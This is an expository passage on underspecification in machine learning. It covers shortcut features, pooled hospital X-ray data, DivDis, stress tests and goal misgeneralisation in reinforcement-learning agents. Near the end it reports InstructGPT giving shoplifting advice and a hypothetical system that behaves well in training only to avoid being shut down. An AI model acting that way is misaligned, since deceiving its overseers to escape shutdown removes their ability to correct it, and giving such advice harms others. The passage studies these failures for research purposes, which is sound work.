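Even when the training data include cases that distinguish between predictors, there may be too few to matter. In the two-feature example, a single such case ruled out every predictor except a = 1, but only because the example required a perfect fit, whereas real pipelines accept small differences in error.

Suppose that in a share α of the training data, x2 is independent of the label, while x1 still equals it. The predictor a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2 has an expected squared error of 2(1 − a)² on these examples and 0 on the rest, so its training error is

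2α(1 − a)²

If the allowed training error is ε, then (1 − a)² can be as large as ε/(2α). The deployment error is 2(1 − a)², so it can be as large as ε/α, up to a maximum of 2, which a predictor reaches by using x2 alone. The table assumes ε = 0.001 and values of a between 0 and 1.

| Share α of distinguishing cases | Smallest a that training tolerates | Largest deployment error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.01 |
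| 1% | 0.78 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.29 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 2 |

When distinguishing cases make up 1% of the data, the ambiguity is much smaller but not gone, since a can lie anywhere from about 0.78 to 1. At 0.01%, the data still permit every predictor they permitted before. Dataset size doesn't matter, because even though a million examples with α = 0.01% contain 100 distinguishing cases, those cases contribute almost nothing to the average error.

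Rare distinguishing cases also have little effect on held-out accuracy. If they make up 0.01% of the test pictures, a classifier that gets all of them wrong loses 0.01 percentage points, far less than the standard deviation of 0.11 points among the 50 copies of ResNet-50. This may be one reason variation persisted among the BiT models despite their much larger training set.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove something similar for nonlinear predictors. They construct a predictor that matches the intended one on all but a tiny share of the training data, but relies on environmental features for almost all data from an environment far enough from the training ones. It does this by switching rules outside regions drawn around each training environment. With 1,000 environmental features and a suitable choice of their distance parameter, the share is at most about 3 in 100 trillion. They argue that,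 with enough environmental features, this predictor will often score better on IRM's objective than the intended one, because it tends to have a lower error on that tiny share. However, they don't show that gradient descent would find it.

Defenders can also point out that the tolerance isn't fixed, because developers can keep training. In the toy model, a = 1 is the only predictor with zero error whenever α is above zero, so gradient descent eventually reaches it. Starting from zero weights with a step size of 0.25, it reaches a = 0.5 almost immediately and then takes about 7.8/α steps to reach 0.99, or about 780 steps for α = 1% and 78,000 for α = 0.01%. A large network might instead memorise the rare examples, which would lower its training error without changing the feature it uses elsewhere.

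More training doesn't help if the intended feature is slightly noisy. Give x1 independent noise with variance 0.1, as in the structural version of the toy model, and the training error becomes 0.1a² + 2α(1 − a)². It is lowest at

a = 2α/(0.1 + 2α)

When distinguishing cases make up 1% of the data (α = 1%), the best predictor in training has a = 0.17 and a deployment error of 1.39, which is worse than always answering 0. Raising a to 0.9 would require distinguishing cases to make up 45% of the data.

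The most direct remedy is to give rare cases more weight. Counting each one 100 times raises an effective share of 0.01% to nearly 1%. But the developer must first know which examples are the rare ones, which requires having already identified the shortcut.

### A second hospital can bring a new shortcut

In data from one hospital, the scanner leaves the same marks on sick and healthy patients' images, so the marks can't help predict disease. When developers add data from a second hospital with a different scanner and a different rate of disease, the marks start to correlate with disease.

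In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of adding a second hospital's training data, using four public collections of chest X-rays, each from a different hospital source. They trained a standard image network to detect one condition at a time, once on X-rays from one hospital and once on X-rays from two, and tested it each time on new patients from both hospitals. They divided these patients into four groups, by hospital and by whether they had the condition, and recorded the lowest of the four accuracies. Nine labels and twelve ways to choose the first and second hospital gave 108 comparisons.

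Adding the second hospital lowered the worst group's accuracy in 47 cases (43%), even though half of the groups in the test came from that hospital. When the researchers kept the total number of pictures constant, the share rose to 51%.

The hospitals differed greatly in how common each condition was. Edema (fluid in the lungs) appeared in 26% of the pictures in one collection and 1.2% in another. In a dataset that pools the two, about 98% of the edema cases come from the first, so a network can do well by recognising the hospital. Recognising it is easy, since a network could tell one pair of hospitals from the other pair with 99.6% accuracy from the central 8 × 8 pixels of a picture.

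The pattern of errors also suggests that the networks used this shortcut. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose among patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the hospital alone and fell among the others. But some of the loss may have a simpler cause. Adding a hospital with few sick patients makes "healthy" the correct answer more often, so a network might give that answer more often even if it couldn't tell the hospitals apart. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 0.16, which suggests that the networks missed most of the sick patients in some groups.

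Defenders of more varied data can answer that careless pooling is to blame. Compton and colleagues tested a common remedy: removing healthy patients from the data of the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two hospitals' rates match. The table gives the share of comparisons in which models trained on data from two hospitals did worse than models trained on data from one.

| Training data from two hospitals | All pictures | Same number of pictures as one hospital |
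|---|---|---|
| Simply pooled | 43% | 51% |
| Balanced | 27% | 16% |

Balancing therefore removes much of the harm, although it also raises the overall rate of disease, so the improvement may not come only from removing the shortcut. Balancing also discards data, and in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, it gave a worse result than simple pooling. The developer must also know that the hospital is the shortcut. Scanners, departments and referral routes may differ within a single hospital, and those differences may be unrecorded.

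Compton and colleagues tested only pairs of hospitals, and in most comparisons adding data from the second hospital improved results for the worst-performing group. They note that Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that training on two sources improved average performance. A new source can therefore improve a model's average performance while making it worse for some patients.

### When mixed data make training less stable

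Broader data might also make it harder to predict which rule a model learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied this in *Sometimes I am a Tree* with small transformers that turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or it could learn the correct English rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The training questions fit both rules, but "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move" separates them, because the first rule produces "doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

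The models also had to copy statements word for word. Some statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the last example, and others had extra clauses only at the end. The researchers varied the mixture of the two kinds and trained 50 models with different seeds for each mixture. All of the models scored 100% on held-out questions.

None of the 50 models learned the correct rule without interrupted statements to copy, but most did when all the copied statements were interrupted. This is a problem for the claim that varying the training data resolves ambiguity only about whatever is varied. A copied statement never shows which auxiliary to move in a question, so the training data still allowed both rules, yet copying interrupted statements changed which rule the models tended to learn. The copying task apparently changed their inductive bias, perhaps because a model that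 has to track a subject across an interruption already represents the structure that the correct rule uses.

Mixtures produced the disagreement that the sceptic expects. When 10% of the copied statements had no interruption, some models ended up applying the correct rule almost every time and others almost never. Many more never settled, and their accuracy on the separating questions rose and fell during training while their held-out accuracy stayed perfect. For those models, the rule a developer got would depend on when training stopped as well as on the seed.

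Qin and colleagues then varied the number of distinct sentence structures among the copied statements, keeping all of them interrupted.

| Distinct structures | Result across 50 seeds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but the correct rule works only on familiar structures |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable during training and inconsistent between seeds |
| 50 or more | Stable, with the correct rule |

A defender of varied data can fairly take this as support, since the instability disappears with enough variety. Going from 3 structures to 10 would make training less stable, but going on to 50 would make it stable. However, variety alone did not lead models to the correct rule. When only 1% of the copied statements were interrupted, adding enough structures among that 1% also made training stable, with the models reliably learning the wrong rule.

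These models had a vocabulary of 72 words and an artificial grammar, which let the researchers count the structures exactly. Nobody has a comparable count for text from the web, so a developer can't tell in advance whether another source would move a model into or out of the unstable range.

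## The case for adding selection criteria instead of more data

A training procedure can produce a good predictor that the usual evaluation fails to select. This happened in DomainBed's experiment with coloured digits, where IRM did far better when examples from the test domain guided the choice of settings. D'Amour and colleagues therefore propose keeping the training data unchanged and adding requirements from the application to choose among the equally accurate predictors.

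### When a requirement costs nothing

Let C be the set of predictors that meet some requirement, such as ignoring the time of day at which staff ordered a blood test. The developer wants a predictor in both F* and C. Every predictor in F* has a held-out risk within ε of the lowest, so if the two sets overlap, the developer can meet the requirement while adding at most ε to the risk. If they don't overlap, meeting the requirement adds more than ε.

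In the two-feature example, requiring that the output not change when x2 changes leaves only a = 1. That choice raises the training error only when x1 is noisy, so the requirement raises it if the failure is structural but not if the failure is due to underspecification.

D'Amour and colleagues tried this with their kidney-injury model by removing the timestamps from its inputs. The new model scored 0.368 in held-out evaluation, compared with 0.346 to 0.366 for the models with timestamps, so removing them apparently did not hurt performance. However, the remaining data could be used to predict the time of day with 85% accuracy, so the model could still have relied on hospital routine.

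### Clinicians' knowledge as a constraint

Developers can also build a requirement into training. Using records of 85,432 patients, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* for a model that predicts whether a patient will survive for ten years after prostate cancer treatment. Ordinary training produced a model that sometimes predicted better survival for more advanced cancer stages, with all other features held fixed, which clinicians would not expect.

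The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature should affect survival. They used the answers and further discussion with one clinician to choose nine features, including age and cancer stage, for which an increase should never raise predicted survival. They trained a second model that had to follow this rule for all nine. Both models had an AUC of 0.77, meaning they ranked a patient who survived above one who did not 77% of the time.

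The team also trained both kinds of model on samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 samples of each size. The constrained models did better with 100 or 200 patients and equally well with more. Even with the largest samples, the two kinds of model made somewhat different predictions.

Vallon's team then reversed the nine rules, so that predicted survival could never fall with age or a more advanced stage. These models did significantly worse at every sample size. The data are therefore consistent with the clinicians' rules but not with their opposites, though reversing all nine together doesn't confirm each rule separately. The test patients also came from the same database as the training patients, so the study doesn't show that the constrained model would work better elsewhere.

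Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model without knowing how it differed from the other. Six clinicians each compared the models on 36 patients, using charts of the five features that mattered most to each prediction. They preferred the constrained model 47.7% of the time, which is close to chance, even though the researchers had selected pairs of models that differed more than most. The clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two charts differed more (p = 0.031), which the researchers see as early evidence that clinicians' preferences could guide training. But the overall result suggests that experts may find it easier to state a rule than to recognise a model that follows it.

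### Three kinds of stress test

When developers can't build a requirement into training, they can test for it afterwards. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test.

| Kind | What it checks | Example | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Whether accuracy differs between groups | A skin-condition classifier's accuracy on each skin type | Labelled examples with the group recorded |
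| Shifted | Accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way | A retinal classifier's accuracy on pictures from an unfamiliar camera | Labelled examples of the new kind |
| Contrastive | Whether changing one detail of an input changes the output | Whether a model rates "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking" | A detail that should make no difference |

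Contrastive tests often take the least work to create, because the developer only needs to know that two outputs should match, not what the correct output is. But a model that gave every input the same answer would pass, so these tests are useful only for choosing among models that are already accurate.

D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between results on different stress tests, so one test can't substitute for the rest. If the correlation between two tests is 0.2, the best of 50 copies on one test will typically score about 2.2 standard deviations above average on that test, but only about 0.45 above average on the other.

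A developer with several requirements therefore needs several tests, and soon runs out of candidates. If results on five tests are unrelated, only one or two of 50 copies will be above average on all five. Retraining until a copy meets every requirement soon takes too many training runs.

### Choosing one predictor or averaging many

Averaging the predictions of many models avoids the need for a stress test. For squared error, its effect follows from an identity:

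error of the average = average error of the models − average squared gap between each model's prediction and the average prediction

The last term is never negative, so the average's error is never higher than the models' mean error, but it can be higher than the best model's. In the two-feature example, suppose nine predictors have a = 0 and one has a = 1. Their average has a = 0.1 and a deployment error of 1.62, compared with a mean error of 1.8 for the individual predictors. One data point where x1 and x2 differ would be enough to pick out the tenth predictor, whose error is 0.

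D'Amour and colleagues found that an average of 50 models never beat the best single model on pixelated photographs. But a developer can only choose the best model if there is a reliable way to identify it.

Deployment data often has no labels. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself during deployment using this unlabeled data. Many test-time adaptation methods make the model more confident in its predictions by lowering their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives each class. Entropy is 0 when one class gets all the probability.

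In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted an image classifier to strongly blurred pictures five times, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were almost identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was only 34.6% accurate. Low entropy is an extra criterion, but it doesn't help choose between these runs because all five meet it about equally well.

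Their method adapts several copies of part of the network while pushing them apart, then averages their predictions. The table gives the same classifier's accuracy when it adapts to one picture at a time.

| Method | Blurred pictures | Average over 15 kinds of image damage |
|---|---|---|
| One adapted model | 38.4% | 60.6% |
| Average of several copies | 47.2% | 62.2% |
| Average of copies trained to give different predictions | 54.8% | 63.4% |

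On the blurred pictures, both averages beat the best of the five single runs. So D'Amour and colleagues' result for pixelated photographs does not always hold, and averaging can be the better option when there are no labels for choosing a single run.

However, averaging models can't restore accuracy when all of them have failed. In another experiment by Shamsi and colleagues, the mix of classes changed over time, and one network's accuracy on foggy pictures fell from 33.6% before adaptation to 1.0% afterwards. Averaging several adapted copies gave 1.4%, and two ways of making the copies differ more gave 1.9% and 4.3%, all far below the accuracy without adaptation.

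### Diversify and Disambiguate

Selection also fails if none of the candidates is good. McCoy and colleagues trained a hundred copies of BERT, and none of them handled passive verbs correctly, so no selection rule could have found one that did. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) therefore first search for predictors that fit the training data in different ways, then choose between them.

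Their running example is a set of labelled photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could use the animal or the background. The method, DivDis, also needs unlabelled photographs from the target setting, where the classifier will be used. Some of these might show cows on sand. It works in three steps:

1. Train one network with two or more heads, which are separate output layers that share the rest of the network. Each head has to classify the labelled photographs correctly.
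2. At the same time, penalise the heads if their predictions on the unlabelled photographs are statistically related.
3. Ask a person to label the few photographs on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most of them right.

The penalty in step 2 is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which measures how much knowing one prediction reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If both heads use the animal, each prediction determines the other, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If one head uses the animal and the other uses the background, the mutual information is 0 bits.

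Simply rewarding disagreement would not work as well, because one head could give the opposite of the other's answer on every unlabelled photograph while relying on the same feature. The two heads' mutual information would still be 1 bit, so DivDis penalises this solution. But a head that called every unlabelled photograph a camel would have a mutual information of 0 with any other head. To prevent this, DivDis can add another penalty that keeps each head's proportions of cows and camels close to an expected value.

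Step 3 needs few labels because it only has to choose between trained predictors. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right whenever they disagree. If the better head is right in 80% of these cases, a single label from them identifies it 80% of the time, and a majority of 15 independent labels identifies it 99.6% of the time. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, though one was enough in an experiment with joined pictures of digits and vehicles.

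A person may not need to label new pictures. In that experiment, maps of the regions each head relied on showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Someone who knew the vehicle was the intended feature could choose the right head by looking at the maps for one training picture.

In the team's clearest test, the training photographs always showed waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

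| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two models trained independently | 34.8% |
| Two models trained independently, then the better one chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between two independently trained models barely helped, probably because both relied on the background. Most of the improvement came from finding a different predictor to choose. DivDis with four labels also beat two methods that trained further on 128 labelled target photographs.

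This comparison also shows why a separate selection step can be more effective than adding the same examples to the training data. Sixteen distinguishing cases make up only 0.0016% of a million training examples, and in the earlier calculation even a 0.01% share left every predictor in the near-optimal set. The same 16 cases can be decisive when they are used only to choose between two heads.

On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on slides from outside the training hospitals. The best of five other methods that also used unlabelled target data reached 86.7%.

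DivDis did less well on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. The table compares DivDis with the best of three earlier methods on CelebA and on the original bird dataset, where a few training pictures show birds against the less common background. Some settings were chosen using only average accuracy, and others using accuracy on the worst group, which requires labeling each validation picture with its group.

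| Measure used to choose the settings | Birds, best earlier method | Birds, DivDis | Faces, best earlier method | Faces, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 86.7% | 85.6% | 81.1% | 55.0% |
| Average accuracy | 62.5% | 81.0% | 40.6% | 55.0% |

DivDis is therefore most useful when nobody has recorded which group each example belongs to. When given that information, the earlier method did slightly better than DivDis on birds and far better on faces.

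The penalty also discourages the intended solution if the features remain correlated in the target data. If 90% of cows there stand on grass and 90% of camels stand on sand, the predictions of a head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background have about 0.53 bits of mutual information. The penalty would then discourage this pair, even though one of the two heads is the intended predictor.

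Lee and colleagues note that DivDis can't produce different predictors if only one function achieves a low training loss. The method therefore addresses underspecification rather than structural failure.

### What the added criteria leave open

The main weakness of D'Amour and colleagues' remedy is that someone has to know what to require of the model. A developer who had never considered that a kidney model might use the time of day would not have removed the timestamps. With DivDis, nobody has to name the shortcut in advance. But a person still has to know the right answer for each picture on which the predictors disagree, and the unlabelled data must contain such pictures.

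Constraints such as the clinicians' rules can apply to patients unlike any in the data, which is an advantage over both stress tests and DivDis. But they cover only the behaviour that someone thought to specify, so a survival model could satisfy all nine rules and still rely on a shortcut involving a feature the rules don't mention.

Using a stress test for selection also makes its results less informative. Suppose 50 copies of a classifier all have a true accuracy of 20% on pixelated pictures, and a developer tests them on 1,000 such pictures. The sampling error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the best copy will typically score almost three points too high by luck. Testing that copy on a fresh set of pixelated pictures would correct this.

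A predictor may pass a stress test for the wrong reason, and fresh pictures of the same kind don't solve this problem. If developers select a retinal classifier for its accuracy on one new camera, it may have learned something specific to that camera. Using the stress test for selection makes it part of the pipeline, and the predictors that pass form a new, smaller near-optimal set. That set may still contain predictors that behave differently on a third camera. To find out, developers need a stress test that they didn't use for selection. If the predictor fails that test and they choose another, they will need yet another test to check the new choice.

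## How the ambiguity extends to the goals of reinforcement learning agents

A wrongly chosen classifier gives wrong answers one at a time, but each action a reinforcement learning agent takes affects what it encounters next. The same ambiguity can therefore determine where the agent ends up.

At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. The return adds up the rewards and gives later ones less weight:

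G = r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + …

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.999, a reward of 10 that is 100 steps away counts as about 9. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average return over the training environments.

A policy is a predictor whose outputs are actions, so the near-optimal set contains every policy whose average return is within ε of the highest. If two reward functions are maximised by the same actions in every training environment, the set includes policies that are optimal for either one. Even a correct reward during training therefore doesn't determine which of the two the agent's behaviour will fit in other environments. The unintended reward function is a proxy goal, and an agent that competently pursues it in new situations shows goal misgeneralisation.

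### A coin that never moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the level. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin against the wall at the right end.

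They then placed the coin at random. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Testing on held-out levels of the original kind would not have revealed this, because the terrain varied widely in those levels but the coin was always in the same place.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than that, which suggests they did not ignore it completely. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten seeds. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

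Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and randomising more levels reduced it further. An agent that missed the coin in all of those 2% of levels would lose only 0.2 of 10 possible points on average. That small loss was evidently enough for training to favour the coin, as expected from the two-feature model when few cases distinguish the features but the intended feature is reliable. The result is good evidence that varied training data helps, though the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

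### Mazes, keys and chests

In a second, less encouraging experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, and made the region larger in steps. The agents improved, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

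In most of the training mazes here, the cheese was not exactly in the corner. But an agent could still do well by heading for the corner and looking for the cheese once it was close, a policy that fails only when the cheese is far from the corner. This may be less of a problem in CoinRun because an agent running to the right passes through most of the level anyway. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it anywhere in the level.

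In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could earn a reward and collecting all of them was a good policy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it was carrying.

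Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because keys appear more often than rewards. Collecting keys was an imperfect proxy for the reward even in training, since an agent that only collected keys would have earned nothing. It was one part of the task, and the agent did too much of it once keys were plentiful.

### Failures of capability and failures of goal

An agent in a new environment may also just stop functioning. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a second player often showed it the order, and the agent learned to follow that player. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it navigated skilfully around the obstacles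 but followed the partner, incurring repeated penalties and scoring far worse than an agent acting at random. This is a failure of goal. The agent kept following the partner even though its observations included the rewards it had just received.

Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell these failures apart. Given the path τ that an agent took, they compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)·p(R), summed over possible goals R

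p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d)·p(d), summed over fixed rules d that react only to what is directly ahead

If the path is more probable assuming the agent pursues some goal than assuming it follows a mechanical rule, a goal explains the path better. If the agent also earns little reward, it has failed by pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers tested this method on paths they had constructed themselves in a small grid. If p is the path's probability, a smaller −log p means a more probable path.

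| Path after the change | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal's new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

The method classified all three correctly, but these were clear cases in a world with few possible goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

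Even a competent agent may not have a single goal. Each CoinRun agent consisted of an actor network, which chose the actions, and a critic network, which estimated the future return and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin did not clearly change them. In one test, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The actor's behaviour fits the goal of moving right, while the critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall, and these two goals had also coincided in training.

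### Cases outside games, and faulty rewards

Shah and colleagues say that a system has a goal in a given setting if it does well at the corresponding task there. This definition is based on behaviour and doesn't assume that the system represents the goal internally. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system was capable of the intended task in the new setting, for instance after a little extra training.

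This definition also covers systems trained without reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknown variables, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The ten samples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking at least one question.

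The definition is broad enough to include the classifier that recognised hospitals instead of pneumonia, which Shah and colleagues list as another example. Calling what that classifier learned a "goal" adds little to calling it a "shortcut". The word "goal" is more useful for agents like the one that followed its partner, because their behaviour over many steps is easier to predict from the outcome it brings about than from each separate action.

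Goal misgeneralisation can also look like the result of a faulty reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on people's preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Training on harmless questions might have taught it to be informative, and it then applied this goal to a harmful question. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have approved of the advice.

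These explanations differ in how the training process would have scored the behaviour if it had come up. Running past the coin in CoinRun would have earned nothing, so the reward was correct and the goal misgeneralised. If InstructGPT's raters would have preferred a refusal, its advice was also goal misgeneralisation, but if they would have preferred the advice, the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that different raters would have given different scores, and Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided. Adding harmful questions to the training data would correct goal misgeneralisation, but it would reinforce the advice if the feedback was at fault.

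Shah and colleagues designed most of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, and they say that these examples give little evidence of how common it is. The agent that followed its partner is an exception, because another team had trained it for other purposes. Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical system that behaves well in training only in order to avoid being shut down, which is the kind of system that the counting argument is about. None of their experiments produced such a system.

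### How far the seed decides

When several goals fit the training environments equally well, an agent's inductive bias, rather than chance, may determine which one it acquires. Langosco and colleagues report that their results were consistent across seeds, which suggests that this bias is strong. In one experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently favouring colour over shape.

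In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found weaknesses in this test. The agent saw a reduced image in which the line was invisible about half the time, while the gem was invisible only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained over 1,000 agents. The agents within each group of 100 or more differed only in their seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes.

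| Trained to reach | Choice in the test | Result across 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, textured background | Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly favoured the gem |
| Yellow line, textured background | Green line or yellow gem | Divided, with many favouring the line |
| Yellow line, black background | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, many without a strong preference |
| Red line, black background | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |

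Their explanation for the first three rows is that a digital image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow is red plus green. On a black background, an agent can detect a yellow line with

a·red + (1 − a)·green

for any a between 0 and 1. This is the two-feature model again. A yellow line gives 1 whatever the value of a, while a red line gives a and a green line gives 1 − a. An agent that relies on green can hardly see a red line, so it goes for the yellow gem. What looked like a general preference for colour over shape was partly an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

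The colour channel doesn't fully explain the agents' choices. An agent that relies on the green channel can see both a green line and a yellow gem, so another feature, perhaps shape, must have led it to choose the line. On black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had no explanation for the last row of the table, since a red line on black appears in only one channel.

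They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Exactly one of them strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line while still navigating well. A developer who retrained an agent ten or twenty times would probably never see such an agent.

How much the seed matters therefore depends on the test. In the third row, the same kind of pipeline produced agents with opposite preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek would have concluded that the seed matters little if they had stopped after the test in the first row.

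An agent's earlier training can also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another, and tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. In contrast to the earlier studies, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Objects in the original maze were often only a few pixels across, which might explain why shape mattered so little there, but it wouldn't explain the difference from Ramanauskas and Şimşek, whose shapes were clearly visible.

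Features of the first goal continued to attract agents after the second stage of training. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 1 and the values of all features are learned at the same rate.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
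|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second stage, "cross" already supplies half of the target, so "black" gains less than it would if training had started fresh. The red cross is now worth 1.25 and the black cross only 1, so this agent would favour the goal of its earlier training over its current one. In practice, agents learn some features faster than others, and Brown and Young fitted those differences to their data. They found that the model predicted the agents' choices almost as well when it ignored the order of the stages. They trained each agent with only one seed, so their study can't compare the effect of the seed with that of earlier training.

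Agents may also switch between goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger report that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often with no apparent reason for the choice. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, much as an explicit instruction would. If so, an agent that pursues the intended goal in one test environment may pursue a different goal in another, and it may have no single "real" goal.

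### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. Researchers have studied mathematically how much observing the agent in more environments can reduce the ambiguity about that function.

Shah and colleagues give an example in which an assistant infers a traveller's preferences from her past flights. Twice she took the only nonstop flight, though it flew at night and other flights were cheaper. Her true reward is −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight, but weights of +1, −5 and −2 on the same features explain both choices equally well. If she is then offered two nonstop daytime flights costing 4 and 8, an assistant that inferred the second set of weights would pick the more expensive flight, although she would prefer the cheaper one.

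The table compares four reward functions in a simple example to show which ambiguities matter. An agent starts at a junction between a left and a right corridor. Each corridor takes two moves to walk, and the episode ends at the far end. The coin is at the right end in environment A and at the left end in environment B. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the second move counts as 0.9.

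| Reward function | A: go right | A: go left | B: go right | B: go left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the coin | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 10 for the coin | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 for the coin, with shaping | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 for reaching the right end | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

An agent with any of the four goals would go right in environment A. Its behavior in environment B would distinguish the fourth goal from the other three, but no environment can distinguish those three from one another, because they always lead to the same actions.

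The third function uses potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here Φ is 5 in the middle of the right corridor and 0 everywhere else. Entering that square earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which looks like a strong incentive to go right. But leaving it costs 5 one step later, which counts as 4.5, so the two cancel. In general, the extra rewards along any path add up to

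(γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + γ²(γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)) + … = −Φ(s0)

as long as Φ is bounded and is 0 wherever an episode ends. The total depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. This holds however the environment responds to the agent's actions. No variety of environments can reveal whether an agent's reward includes shaping, but since shaping never changes which policy is best, this ambiguity is harmless.

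### Which ambiguities shrink

Mixed goals lie between the harmless and the harmful cases. Suppose the agent's reward is q for the coin and 1 − q for the right end, with the coin on the left. If the left corridor is d steps longer than the right one, the agent goes for the coin when 0.9^d·q > 1 − q, which means

q > 1/(1 + 0.9^d)

| Extra steps to the coin | What choosing the coin implies |
|---|---|
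| 0 | q > 0.50 |
| 10 | q > 0.74 |
| 20 | q > 0.89 |
| 40 | q > 0.985 |

Each longer corridor rules out more mixtures, provided the agent still goes for the coin.

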